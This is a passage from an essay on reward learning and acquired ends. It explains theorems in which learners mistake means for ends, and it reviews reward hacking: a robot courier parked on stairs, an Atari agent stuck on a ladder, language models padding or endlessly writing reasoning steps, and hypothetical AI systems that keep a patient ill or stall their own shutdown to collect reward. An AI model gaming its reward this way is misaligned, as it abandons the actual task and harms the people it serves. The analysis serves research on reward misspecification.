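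These arguments support some acquired ends more than others. Nebel imagines picking up a stranger's ten-dollar bill just as one of your own blows away and lands in the stranger's hand. Neither of you has anything to regret, because one bill is as good as another. Cohen's point about particular things therefore gives the miser no reason to keep his hoard, unless he loves those particular coins. The walker likewise has no reason to cherish yesterday's 12,000 steps. But the mother has a reason to cherish her child, and she would be right to refuse to exchange him for one who was kinder to her and demanded less of her, even though she first looked after him only out of duty.

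## What happens when a reward learner treats means as ends?

An assistant that keeps serving Alice vegetables she dislikes, because it has mistaken her means to health for an end, does only modest harm. Marklund and colleagues asked whether mistaking means for ends could do much more harm. We might expect not, because a system rewarded for reaching states people consider promising should learn to do a job roughly as people would, and programmers often reward intermediate steps on purpose to speed up learning.

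But hand-written rewards of this kind have gone wrong before. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a bicycle-steering agent for getting closer to its destination, and it learned to circle the destination without arriving. In a boat-racing game, an agent rewarded for hitting targets along the course kept circling to hit the same ones and never finished a lap. In both cases, people had put a large reward on a means. Marklund and colleagues asked what a very small reward would do, and whether a system could make the same mistake when it learned its reward from people's choices.

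### Mixing state value into reward

In their definition, a learned reward conflates means and ends when it is a blend of the true reward and the state value:

c × learned reward + k = (1 − β) × true reward + β × optimal state value

The degree of conflation, β, is above 0 and at most 1. When β is 1, the learned reward is the state value. The positive constant c allows for differences of scale, and the constant k for differences of shift. Doubling every reward, or adding 5 to all of them, does not change which behaviour is best, so neither counts as an error.

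The system in Marklund and colleagues' example never stops, so its total reward could grow without limit. They therefore judge behaviour by its average reward per step, which requires a small adjustment to state value. A state's optimal value is now the total amount by which a system's reward will exceed the best possible average if it starts in that state and acts as well as it can. Only differences in value between states matter.

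### A courier on the stairs

The example has three states. In the common state the reward is 0, and a system that tries to leave succeeds with probability ε at each step. It then reaches the instrumental state, where the reward is −1. From there it can move to the terminal state, which has a large reward, M, and leads back to the common state. But it can also stay in the instrumental state indefinitely.

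Suppose a robot courier waits at a depot for a parcel, climbs some stairs, delivers the parcel and returns to the depot. Climbing the stairs gives a small negative reward of −1, and delivering the parcel gives M = 20. A parcel arrives with probability ε = 0.02 at each step, so the robot waits 50 steps on average. It then spends one step on the stairs and one at the customer's door. An average round therefore takes 52 steps and earns 19, or about 0.37 per step. If the robot stood on the stairs forever, it would earn −1 per step, the worst possible average.

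Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the stairs 1 instead of −1. A round then earns 21 in 52 steps, or about 0.40 per step, while standing on the stairs earns 1 per step. A robot that maximises the learned reward will carry its first parcel to the stairs and stay there. A delivery still earns 20 times as much as a step on the stairs, but after each one the robot has to go back for another long wait.

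Staying becomes the better choice when the learned reward of the instrumental state is higher than that of the common state and also passes this tipping point:

tipping point = (learned reward of the common state + ε × learned reward of the terminal state) ÷ (1 + ε)

With these numbers the tipping point is 0.39. If parcels arrive more often (ε = 1/15), the tipping point rises to 1.25, so a learned reward of 1 for the stairs does no harm.

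| | ε = 0.02 | ε = 1/15 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Learned reward per step for staying on the stairs | 1 | 1 |
| Learned reward per step for moving on | 0.40 | 1.24 |
| What the robot does | Stays | Moves on |
| True reward per step that results | −1 | 1.12 |
| Degree of conflation at which it would start to stay | 7% | 13% |

The last row follows from the state values. When ε is 0.02, a robot on the stairs has avoided an average wait of 50 steps, each worth about 0.37, so the state value of the stairs is 18.27 higher than the depot's. Their true reward is only 1 lower, so a small share of state value is enough to make the stairs look attractive. A blend with about 10% state value gives a learned reward of 1.

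The first theorem extends this to any degree of conflation above zero. If M is large enough and ε small enough, any behaviour that maximises the average learned reward earns an average true reward of −1. The proof shows that ε below β/3 and M above 9/β² are sufficient. For a 10% blend, that means ε below 0.033 and M above 900. These bounds are stricter than necessary, since in the courier's case a 7% blend was enough with M at only 20.

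The error is more dangerous when the end matters more. A larger M raises the state value of the stairs, so the same share of that value adds more to the stairs' learned reward. As ε approaches zero, the degree of conflation needed to trap the robot approaches 1/M. That limit is 5% if a delivery is worth 20 and 0.1% if it is worth 1,000.

### Judging a clip by where it leads

A learner could make this mistake without anyone giving it a bad answer. When people choose between short clips of behaviour, the learner assumes that they score each clip and tend to pick the one with the higher score:

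chance of choosing clip A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%, and if A scores 2 more than B, it is 88%. The learner also needs an assumption about where the scores come from, usually that a clip's score is the total reward of the states it shows.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, argue that people look beyond the end of a clip when they judge it. They imagine a robot that has to reach treasure quickly and gets a small penalty of −1 for each step. One clip shows it taking a single step towards a dead end, and another shows two steps towards the treasure. The first clip has the higher total reward, −1 against −2, but most people would choose the second. Similarly, a chess player who cares only about winning will usually prefer a clip in which the opponent loses a queen. A learner that ignored the rest of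 the game might infer that the player wants to capture queens for their own sake.

Marklund and Van Roy proposed that people score clips by what is called the bootstrapped return:

score of a clip = total reward shown in the clip + state value of its last state

The state value here is the person's own estimate, which may be wrong. Someone who mistook the dead end for a shortcut would choose the first clip, even though they wanted the treasure just as much.

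People's choices support the idea that they look ahead. W. Bradley Knox and colleagues collected choices between clips for *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) and found that these depended on how good the first and last states were, as well as on the reward in between. But according to *SP3O* (2026), most learners still use the older assumption, partly because a score based only on the clip is easy to calculate.

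Suppose people judge clips of the courier by their bootstrapped return. Both clips in a pair start at the depot and last one step. In one, the courier reaches the stairs, and in the other it is still waiting at the depot. People almost always choose the first clip, because the state value of the stairs is 18.27 higher than the depot's. The learner is built on the assumption that only the reward within each clip matters, so it can fit these choices only by making the learned reward of the stairs 18.27 higher than the depot's.

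Next, people compare a clip in which the robot goes from the stairs to the customer's door with one in which it stays on the stairs. The door's state value is only 1.37 higher, because a robot on the stairs is already one step from delivering. People choose the door about 80% of the time, so the learner infers that the door's reward is 1.37 higher, when the true difference is 21. People judged both pairs sensibly, but a robot that maximises the resulting reward will never deliver anything.

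The second theorem of Marklund and colleagues states this for any environment with a limited number of states:

learned reward of a state = state value of that state + a constant

The learner reaches complete conflation, with β equal to 1, if it has unlimited data from people who choose by bootstrapped return. Each pair of clips must also show two single steps from the same starting state, and the comparisons must link all the states, directly or through other states.

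The third theorem applies this result to the three-state example. A system that maximises the reward it has learned in this way earns a true average of −1 whenever:

M > (1 + ε + ε²) ÷ (1 − ε²)

When ε is 1/15, M needs to be only about 1.08. So although a learned reward of 1 for the stairs was harmless at that setting, learning from people's choices between single steps would still leave the robot standing there.

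Real clips usually last longer than one step. Marklund and colleagues say the learner will then learn a mixture of reward and state value, and severe misalignment will still follow, but their theorems do not cover this case. Longer clips should help when they show people more of the actual reward. They will help less when rewards are rare, because most clips will show none and people will have little to judge except what each clip seems likely to lead to.

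### The agent on the ladder

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the problem with an experiment from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), which trained agents on nine Atari games without letting them see the score. The agents learned from recordings of an expert player and from choices between clips lasting about 1.7 seconds. In one game, Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. A video accompanying the study shows an agent climbing to the top rung and staying there.

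The learned reward was high as the agent climbed the ladder, which Marklund and colleagues take as a sign of conflation. They also note that the agent could stay on the ladder indefinitely but could not keep finishing the level. The ladder therefore resembles the courier's stairs.

But people who looked ahead probably did not cause this failure. It happened after Ibarz and colleagues froze a learned reward function that had worked well and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The function seems to have come from a simulated judge, a program that compared clips by the game points in them and never looked ahead. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) attributes the ladder to human choices in an experiment that Paul Christiano and colleagues published in 2017, but that experiment did not use this game.

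Timing is a likelier cause. Ibarz and colleagues found that the learned rewards matched the true ones less closely over short intervals, and that agents could exploit this in some games. A learner trained only on which clip was better has data that don't show which moment earned the points, so it may give some of the credit to whatever came just before. A means can therefore be rewarded even when the judge looks only at results.

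Real people caused a related problem in the same study. The researchers had told them to judge only what they could see in each clip. Yet in Pong and Breakout, people cared more about the agent hitting the ball than scoring points, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In games that required a lot of exploration, people favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be heading somewhere useful. Their choices created what Ibarz and colleagues called "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive behaviour.

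The study also suggests a simple safeguard, which is to keep updating the learned reward during training. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting failures like the ladder one only when they froze the reward. When the judge kept comparing new clips, it could mark down a bad trick soon after the agent discovered it.

### A therapist that never finishes

Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble in any environment where the high-reward states are hard to revisit and some promising state is easy to revisit but unrewarding in itself. Their hypothetical example is an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, such as the compulsive hand-washer.

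Human therapists often treat this disorder by exposing patients to a thought that triggers the compulsion and asking them to resist the compulsion, at first for perhaps a minute and later for longer. Suppose a developer trains the AI on people's choices between transcripts of such sessions. People will tend to choose a session in which the patient resists for a minute, because resisting is a step towards recovery. The AI may learn to value a minute of resistance for its own sake.

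Suppose each one-minute exercise earns a learned reward of 1 and a cure earns 30. If treatment takes ten weekly sessions, a patient who recovers yields a total reward of about 40 and then leaves. A patient who comes every week for two years and never progresses beyond one-minute exercises yields about 100. An AI that maximised the learned reward over those two years would keep the patient ill unless it could quickly replace cured patients with new ones.

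A responsible company would probably notice that nobody was getting better, and Marklund and colleagues accept that it would then fix the fault. They worry that the AI might next settle on another intermediate step, which would need its own fix. Their other hypothetical case is a system that people want to shut down. If the system earns some reward for each step towards shutting down, it may keep taking these steps and never finish. It would then stay on to collect more of this reward, rather than because it needs to be running to achieve some other goal.

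### Rewarding each step of reasoning

Developers often train language models to solve problems in several written steps, and some give a reward for each step as well as for the final answer. A common way to score a step is to have a model continue from it many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. If eight continuations out of ten succeed, the step gets 0.8. This score estimates state value, since it describes where the step is likely to lead. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* that developers often use it as though it were a reward.

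Rewarding separate steps has produced failures much like the courier's. In *Stop Summation* (2025), researchers trained a model on the sum of its step rewards. Steps in which the model was thinking about the problem tended to score well, so it learned to write only such steps and never solved the problem. Thinking is useful only as a means to an answer, but every extra thinking step added to the total. The researchers fixed this by counting only the lowest reward among the remaining steps, so that adding more good steps could no longer raise the total.

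*ScalePRM* (2025) reports a similar result from a reward that gave 40% of the weight to the average step score and 60% to a verdict on the solution. During training, the average number of steps rose along with the reward. Padding can raise the average step score. If one of two steps is wrong, half are right, but adding eight trivial correct steps makes nine out of ten right. Under a different scheme, the model instead wrote its whole solution as a single step.

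These experiments show that rewarding a means can mislead a language model, but they do not test the theorems directly, because neither measured how closely the step rewards followed state value. In *Stop Summation*, the model may have learned to write steps that scored highly because of how they looked, whether or not they made a correct answer more likely.

Kim and colleagues come closer to the theory. They argue that people judge unfinished reasoning by imagining how it will continue and comparing it with what the model could have written instead. They built a training method on this assumption and report consistent gains on mathematical problems and on data about people's preferences. The gains are encouraging but are indirect evidence about conflation, because a method can work better for other reasons. They support their claim about how people judge mainly with earlier psychology research.

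Sceptics doubt that such failures will become severe in capable systems. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses an agent that collects keys and ignores the chests they open. It argues that any current language model could explain why this is a mistake, and that many such examples depend on very simple systems. That is a fair criticism of the ladder example. But a system that can explain a mistake may still make it if training rewards it. For example, the model that wrote only thinking steps could presumably have explained that a problem also needs an answer.

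### How far the theorems reach

The first and third theorems apply only to the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general result to future work. They also think their definition of conflation is too strict for real settings. With three states, a learned reward can easily be an exact blend of reward and state value. With thousands of states, the errors would have to be proportional to state value in every state, which is very unlikely. Marklund and colleagues still expect real learned rewards to be biased towards state value, but they have no formula for the effect of a bias that varies between states.

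The theorems also assume that the system finds the behaviour with the highest learned reward. Developers of language models often penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, which may keep it from getting that far. The theorems further assume that the task never ends. If the courier worked fixed shifts of 100 steps, it would maximise its learned reward by waiting on the stairs with its first parcel and delivering it just before the shift ended. Its owner would still be unhappy, but would get one delivery per shift instead of none.

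For acquired ends, the most important assumption is that the true reward of the instrumental state stays at −1. Suppose a postman used to dislike climbing stairs but now enjoys it, so his true reward for a step on the stairs has risen to 1. A learned reward of 1 would then be correct, and an assistant that installed a lift to spare him the climb would have mistaken an end for a means.

Even so, under this calculation the postman would stand on the stairs for ever with somebody's parcel, because the thousandth time step earns as much reward as the first. People usually tire of what they enjoy, even things they want for their own sake. A learner that correctly recognised the postman's new end could still serve him badly if it gave that end the same reward at every time step.

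## Can a learner tell an acquired end from a means?

An assistant would have to find out that the postman had come to enjoy the stairs before it could decide how long he should stand on them. That is hard because, like Alice with her vegetables, he did the same thing every day before and after the change.

A learner can make two opposite errors. Conflation means scoring a means as an end. The opposite error, which we can call stripping, means leaving a real end out of the reward function because it looks like a means. Acquired ends are especially prone to stripping because each has a history of being useful. Guarding against one error also makes the other more likely. A learner that refused to reward anything that led to something good would never conflate, but it would tell a retired joiner who builds tables for the sake of the work to stop as soon as a shop could supply the table.

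### The Saturday baker

Suppose someone bakes a loaf every Saturday. On reading A, she wants the bread and dislikes the work, so the bread is worth 5 to her and the baking is worth -2. On reading B, she cares little for the bread and enjoys baking, so the bread is worth 1 and the baking is worth 2. On both readings, the total is 3, while staying in bed is worth 0.

Her occasional lapses don't help the learner tell the two readings apart. If she follows the choice rule from the previous section, a gap of 3 means she bakes on about 95% of Saturdays under both readings. Many changes in her circumstances don't help either. If more expensive flour adds 1 to the cost of baking, the gap falls to 2 under both readings, and in both cases she gives up baking once the extra cost passes 3.

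The two readings predict different choices if someone offers her a free loaf, identical to her own, on a day when she has no use for two. On reading A, she stops baking, because taking the free loaf is worth 5 to her and baking is worth 3. On reading B, she keeps baking, because baking is worth 3 and taking the free loaf is worth 1.

The readings could also describe one woman at different times. She may have started to bake because her village had no bakery, then come to love it over ten years. If her liking for bread faded as her liking for baking grew, reading A was correct at the start and reading B is correct now.

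An assistant that guesses can make either mistake. If it leaves her to bake when reading A is true, she gets 3 instead of 5. If it orders bread and cancels the baking when reading B is true, she gets 1 instead of 3. If it offers her the loaf, she gets the best result available to her, which is 5 under reading A and 3 under reading B, and the assistant learns from her answer.

Unfortunately, a habitual baker also bakes on. She may value bread at 5 and dislike the work, as in reading A, but start kneading every Saturday before the free loaf crosses her mind. To tell her apart from someone who enjoys baking, we can block her usual route, as the stopped ferry did for the sailor. Say her oven breaks, and using a neighbour's would cost her an extra 1:

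| Baker | Ordinary Saturday | Free loaf | Free loaf and a broken oven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading A | Bakes | Takes the loaf | Takes the loaf |
| Reading B | Bakes | Bakes | Bakes next door |
| Reading A, with a habit | Bakes | Bakes | Takes the loaf |

The last column assumes that a person who has to stop and think will then do what she wants. It would still misclassify a baker who wrongly believed the free loaf was full of additives, because she too would go next door.

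### Different rewards, same behaviour

The two readings of the baker are an instance of a general result. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked how far a programmer can change a reward function without changing which behaviour is best. Besides rescaling every reward, the programmer can safely use potential-based shaping, which means giving each state any number at all, its potential, and adding the difference in potential to the reward for each move:

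shaped reward = original reward + discount × potential of the next state − potential of the current state

Potential works like height on a walk. The net change in height depends only on where the walk starts and ends, so it gives no reason to prefer one route over another between the same two points.

Ignoring discounting, we can shape reading A's rewards with a potential of 4 for having a loaf and 0 for every other state. Baking moves her from no loaf to a loaf, so its shaped reward is −2 + 4 − 0 = 2. Eating the loaf moves her back to having none, so its shaped reward is 5 + 0 − 4 = 1. These are the rewards in reading B. The two readings produce the same behavior on Saturdays because each is a shaped version of the other.

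This helps someone building a robot. The courier in the previous section stood on the stairs because it collected a reward there at every step. A potential would reward it once for arriving, give it nothing for standing still, and subtract the same reward when it left. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of hand-written rewards to bonuses that lacked this form. They also proved that any other kind of change to the reward can make the best behaviour worse in some environment, so a programmer would need to know more about the environment to rule this out.

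The same result makes it harder to infer a person's goals, and even watching the person learn may not help. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with correspondingly higher estimates of what its actions will bring. The two make the same updates throughout, and for a broad class of ways of choosing actions, their behaviour is indistinguishable. An extra reward for a means can therefore look just like optimism about where the means will lead.

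Economists who infer preferences from behaviour face the same problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of both fields, describes a trivial estimate that fits any behaviour perfectly. It sets the reward for each act to the logarithm of the probability that the person does it. For the baker, this gives about −0.05 for baking and −3.05 for staying in bed. If she always eats what she bakes, eating gets the logarithm of 1, which is 0. The estimate therefore assigns the whole gap of 3 to the act of baking and no value to the bread. This is the most extreme form of conflation, and observing more ordinary Saturdays would never provide evidence against it.

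Economists usually handle this problem by assuming that the reward for one act in each situation is already known. Suppose they assume that throwing bread away is worth 0 to a baker. She should then eat about 99% of her loaves if bread is worth 5 to her and about 73% if it is worth 1, so they could infer bread's value from the share she eats. But if she hates waste, so that throwing bread away is really worth −4 to her, she will eat 99% of her loaves even though bread is worth only 1. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong assumption of this kind gives wrong rewards while still fitting the behaviour perfectly.

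A learner that only has to predict or copy behaviour in unchanged conditions doesn't need to tell an acquired end from a means. Google has inferred drivers' route preferences from 110 million trips and, according to Rawat and Rust, improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16–24%. Those recommendations would be much the same whether drivers take the coast road for the view itself or because the view calms them. The distinction matters when actions start to have different results, because shaped rewards that led to the same behaviour before can then lead to different behaviour.

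Suppose a learner starts from the true reading A, adds the potential of 4, and then predicts what she will do when offered a free loaf. If it records the 4 as part of the reward for baking, it will predict that she keeps baking. If it records the 4 as a reward for getting a loaf by any route, accepting the free loaf earns 4 and eating it earns 1. The total of 5 beats the 3 from baking, so the learner will correctly predict that she stops. Baking is an end for her only if she still values it when there is an easier way to get the loaf.

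### When the person makes mistakes

So far, the learner could assume that the baker acts sensibly apart from her habit and some random lapses. Without that assumption, its problem is harder. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns the person's wants into behaviour and includes all their biases and habits. The learner has to infer both the reward function and the planner from behaviour alone.

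Any reward function can fit the observed behavior, given a suitable planner. If the learner assumes nothing about the planner, then whatever it does, its shortfall will be at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits the evidence.

Scientists often deal with an excess of explanations by choosing the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and found that three absurd accounts are about as simple as any. Applied to the baker, they are:

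- She wants nothing, and her planner makes her bake regardless.
- She wants to do whatever she is doing at each moment, and her planner picks what she wants.
- She hates whatever she is doing at each moment, and her planner picks what she hates most.

The proof is that any account that reproduces her behaviour contains enough information to describe it, so the account cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour alone. Each absurd account adds only a line or two to that description. Similarly, reversing all the wants in a sensible account and making the planner pursue the opposite of what she wants leaves the behaviour the same and adds only two minus signs.

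Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the absurd accounts are among the simplest, but they only argued that a sensible account is more complicated, because it has to include many details about human error, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The result also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the right answer is very short. Neither limitation helps rule out the reversed account, which is about as simple as the sensible one in any ordinary programming language.

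A learner could explain a baker's behavior by saying that she wants nothing and acts only from habit, or that she wants whatever she does, so every act is an end. A preference for simplicity gives it almost no reason to choose between these explanations, let alone to correctly identify which acts are ends. More tests won't necessarily help, because someone can describe a planner that fits whatever she does next. If she keeps baking despite being given a free loaf, she may love baking, or she may love bread and have a planner that repeats what she did last Saturday.

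People nevertheless judge each other's motives every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these beliefs normative assumptions and argue that nobody could learn them from behaviour alone. The broken-oven test relied on one such assumption, that people do what they want when they have time to think.

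Such assumptions will never be exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most methods use simple models of behaviour that people are known not to follow. For example, the models usually assume that people discount the future at a steady rate, but many give extra weight to the present. A baker who stays in bed on cold mornings because she gives extra weight to the present may appear to dislike baking more than she does. Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone can remove all such errors, or all ambiguity, except in very narrow settings. In practice, we therefore need to know how wrong a model can be before it gives a seriously wrong answer.

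### Four remedies

One remedy is to learn from people's judgments of clips instead of from their actions. A learner can use Marklund and Van Roy's bootstrapped return to estimate the rewards in a clip separately from what the person expects to happen afterward, which separates the person's goals from their beliefs.

We could show the baker two clips that end with the same loaf on her table. In one she bakes it, and in the other a neighbour leaves it. Whatever she expects from the loaf is the same in both, so it cancels out and leaves only the reward for baking. On reading A she should choose the baking clip about 12% of the time, and on reading B about 88%. This test avoids having to supply her with free bread for months. It should also weaken the influence of habit, since she judges the clips away from her kitchen counter.

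Marklund and Van Roy tested the idea with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a grid of 25 squares. One of them wrongly believed that the robot could walk through a wall and come out on the opposite side. Their choices differed, yet the method recovered the same goal from both. It needed about 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for 25 squares. The method learned faster when it used only pairs of clips that ended in the same place.

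The method assumes that people can tell from a clip whether they are getting what they want, and that the learner's description of each state includes everything they care about. Two clips that both end with a loaf may leave the baker in different states if baking also makes the house smell of bread or keeps her in practice for her daughter's wedding. The learner would then mistake these benefits for a love of baking. Marklund and colleagues later suggested that separating ends from means perfectly may be too difficult, which is worrying if confusing the two even slightly can do serious harm.

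Knox and colleagues proposed a different account of how people judge clips in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They argued that people look at how well the decisions in a clip were made, which they measured by regret:

regret of a clip = state value at the start − (total reward shown in the clip + state value at the end)

This formula applies when each action has only one possible result. A clip of perfect decisions has a regret of 0. In one example, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall, and the second shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because its car has not hit anything yet, while the scrape lowers the second clip's reward. Most people would prefer the second clip, which has the lower regret. In a delivery game, regret also predicted people's choices better than total reward did.

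Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited choices based on regret are enough to find a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one. That may be all we need for a robot, but it doesn't distinguish the two readings of the baker. On an ordinary Saturday, baking has a regret of 0 and staying in bed a regret of 3 on both readings. Regret measures how well she acted, and she acts equally well whether she bakes for the bread or for the sake of baking. The regrets differ only if the clips include the free loaf, in which case baking has a regret of 2 on reading A and 0 on reading B.

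A regret-based learner also has to assume that people know which actions are best. Suppose the baker avoids the free loaf because she wrongly thinks it is unhealthy. A learner that models the loaves as identical, and assumes she knows they are, will conclude that she loves baking. A learner using Marklund and Van Roy's model could avoid this mistake by treating the two loaves as separate states and allowing for her to expect more from her own loaf.

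*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines another danger, that people judge by regret while the learner assumes they add up rewards. The learner then scores each act by how far it falls short of the best one, so baking and eating both get 0 and staying in bed gets −3. These scores are enough to get a robot to bake on Saturdays, but they don't show that anybody wanted bread. By contrast, it does no harm to assume Marklund and Van Roy's model if people only add up the rewards they see, because the learner can set all their expectations to zero.

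The obvious alternative is to ask the baker. A good question would be whether she would still bake if the same loaf arrived free every week. "Do you like baking?" is less useful because, on reading A, she might say yes just because she likes the results. But people don't always know their own reasons, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions changes what people say about their values. In another study they cite, some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one side.

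These are reasons to ask more than once and in different ways, not to avoid asking. A person's answer can show whether they bake because they love it, out of habit, or because of a false belief about additives, which their behaviour alone may never reveal. To use such answers, a learner needs the normative assumption that people's considered statements about their ends are usually roughly true. This seems at least as safe as assuming that everything people do is nearly optimal.

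The last remedy is to wait until circumstances change and see what people do. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) discusses how combining behaviour from several tasks reduces ambiguity. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments are enough to determine a person's rewards, apart from a constant, if actions lead to sufficiently different results in each. An ordinary Saturday and one with a free loaf are a simple example of two environments. The proof assumes that the learner knows how the person turns rewards into choices, but Armstrong and Mindermann say we cannot take that for granted.

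It is also unclear how long the learner should watch her. A week is too short, because habit or a high cached value could keep her baking for a while. A year may be too long, because with free bread she might lose her love of baking in that time, or start to love it once she no longer has to bake.

### Goals that change

That last difficulty affects nearly all of these methods. Even those that allow for noise, bias and false beliefs usually assume that goals are fixed, which is false when a person acquires a new end.

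Suppose the baker is offered a run of free loaves in her first year, when reading A is true, and another in her tenth, when reading B is true. She accepts about 88% of the loaves in the first year and 12% in the tenth. A learner that fits one reward function to equal amounts of data from both years will assign a reward of 3 to bread and 0 to baking. This implies that she has never cared whether she bakes and accepts each free loaf with a probability of 50%, which is wrong for both years. More data of the same kind will only make the learner more confident in this result.

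*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people whose behaviour changes because they are still finding out what is good for them, such as a viewer who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. If the viewer's choices become nearly as good as possible on average, a learner can find the best choice by copying the latest one. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that, under this assumption, no method can guarantee to recover how much the viewer likes each kind of film. Counting past choices does recover this under a stronger assumption, that the viewer chooses noisily but with increasingly accurate estimates.

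In this model, the viewer's true reward never changes, only the viewer's knowledge of it. For the baker, this would imply that she had always loved baking and took ten years to notice. Whether her ends changed or she only discovered them may not matter for planning next Saturday, because both explanations give most weight to her recent choices, but it does matter for predicting what she will do later. If she has discovered what she likes, her behaviour should settle down, whereas if her ends have changed once, they may change again.

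*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lets the rewards themselves vary over time. This allows even more reward functions to fit the same behaviour, so the method needs a further assumption, such as that rewards rarely change. That assumption would suit someone who converts to a religion and stops eating pork, but it suits the baker less well. She behaves the same on ordinary Saturdays before and after she comes to love baking, so a learner built to infer few changes would tend to date that love to the week when the second run of free loaves began, which is years too late.

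A defender of fixed rewards could reply that any change of ends can be written as a fixed rule about a person's history. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their framework can handle behaviour that depends on the past by treating the whole past as part of the present state. For the baker, the rule might be that baking is worth −2 for the first 300 loaves and 2 after that.

This preserves the assumption in theory, but the learner observes only one history per person, so it would have to guess the 300-loaf threshold from other people, who may never have come to love baking. The rule also gives a system that maximises her reward a new incentive to hurry her through the first 300 loaves, even if she only wanted something to eat. If the value of bread stayed at 5, each Saturday after the three-hundredth loaf would be worth 7 to her instead of 3.

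## Which ends should reward learning target?

Suppose a learner could tell every acquired end from every means. Its designers would still have to decide which of them it should serve.

Consider a woman who started growing vegetables because she could not afford to buy them, and who over the years has come to love gardening for itself. A season of growing gives her 2 for the food, −3 for the labour and 4 for the gardening itself. Buying the same vegetables, which she can now afford, would give her 2 for the food and −1 for the expense. Her AI assistant has to decide whether to replace the garden with a standing order from the grocer.

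If the assistant counts everything, growing is worth 2 − 3 + 4 = 3 and buying is worth 2 − 1 = 1. If it leaves out the 4 for gardening itself, because gardening was once only a way to get food, growing is worth −1 and buying is still worth 1. The facts about her are the same in both cases, so which option scores higher depends on which of her wants the reward function is supposed to represent.

### The wants she started with

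One option is to serve the basic drives, such as hunger, comfort and safety, and to treat all the wants that grew out of them as strategies for satisfying those drives. The assistant would then buy the vegetables.

The blog post *Disentangling Our Terminal and Instrumental Values* (2023) comes close to this view. It argues that most human values are subgoals, including virtually all those we don't share with other animals. Wealth, prestige and health, for example, largely make sense as ways of gaining the power to get other things. The post also suggests that people tend to overstate how many of their goals are terminal.

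This target is attractive because it keeps the original purpose of people's means in view. Merton's officials went wrong because they forgot the purpose of their rules, and a system that always returned to the original purpose could not make that mistake. People's original drives are probably also more alike than their acquired ends, so a system that served many people would face fewer conflicts.

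It is hard to know how far back to trace a want. Hunger exists because animals that ate left more descendants. If a want stops counting whenever it arose to serve something else, reproduction should replace hunger as the target. The economist Robin Hanson, whom the post quotes, describes one extreme, in which a person could regard everything about themselves that won't help their descendants win out in the long run as a random error. Few gardeners would want an assistant that thought this way.

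A defender can reply that evolution doesn't want anything, so the chain can stop at hunger, the first want in it that anybody actually had. This answers the regress well, but it doesn't explain why a person's first wants should outrank their later ones. The debunking arguments that Dale and Saad discuss cast doubt on evolved drives at least as much as on a love of gardening.

The results can also be cruel. If a man first looked after his stepdaughter to please her mother, this assistant would cancel his visits to the girl once the couple separated. Early drives are useful evidence when a system knows little else about someone, but they seem a poor target for reward learning.

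### The wants she has now

An assistant that served the gardener's present ends would count the 4 and leave the garden alone. She would lose just as much without the garden even though her love of gardening began with a need for cheap food.

Shard theory, developed by the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, gives this answer some psychological support. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner worked, summarises it in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). On this theory, human values are influences on our decisions that particular situations activate. When someone sees a friend smile, the reward centre in their brain responds, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Over time, the person develops a lasting pull towards friendship.

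If that is right, most of what people value began as something that happened to lead to a reward, and there may be no purer set of ends for a learner to find.

But explaining how values form doesn't establish which of them a system should serve. The compulsive hand-washer's urge to return to the sink is also an influence that particular situations activate. A system that served every such influence according to its strength would help him keep washing. One reply is that he also wants to be rid of the urge, but that doesn't apply to the walker, who is proud of her steps.

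Present wants can also conflict from one day to the next. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a hypothetical woman with health problems who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that and order fast food. If the assistant always follows her latest request, she can't use it to hold herself to a decision, but if it refuses, it overrules what she is asking for now.

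### The wants she would have on reflection

A third answer is to target what people would want if they were better informed and had thought more carefully. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) illustrates this with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would honour his choice but not help him, since he would have chosen box B if he had known where the diamond was.

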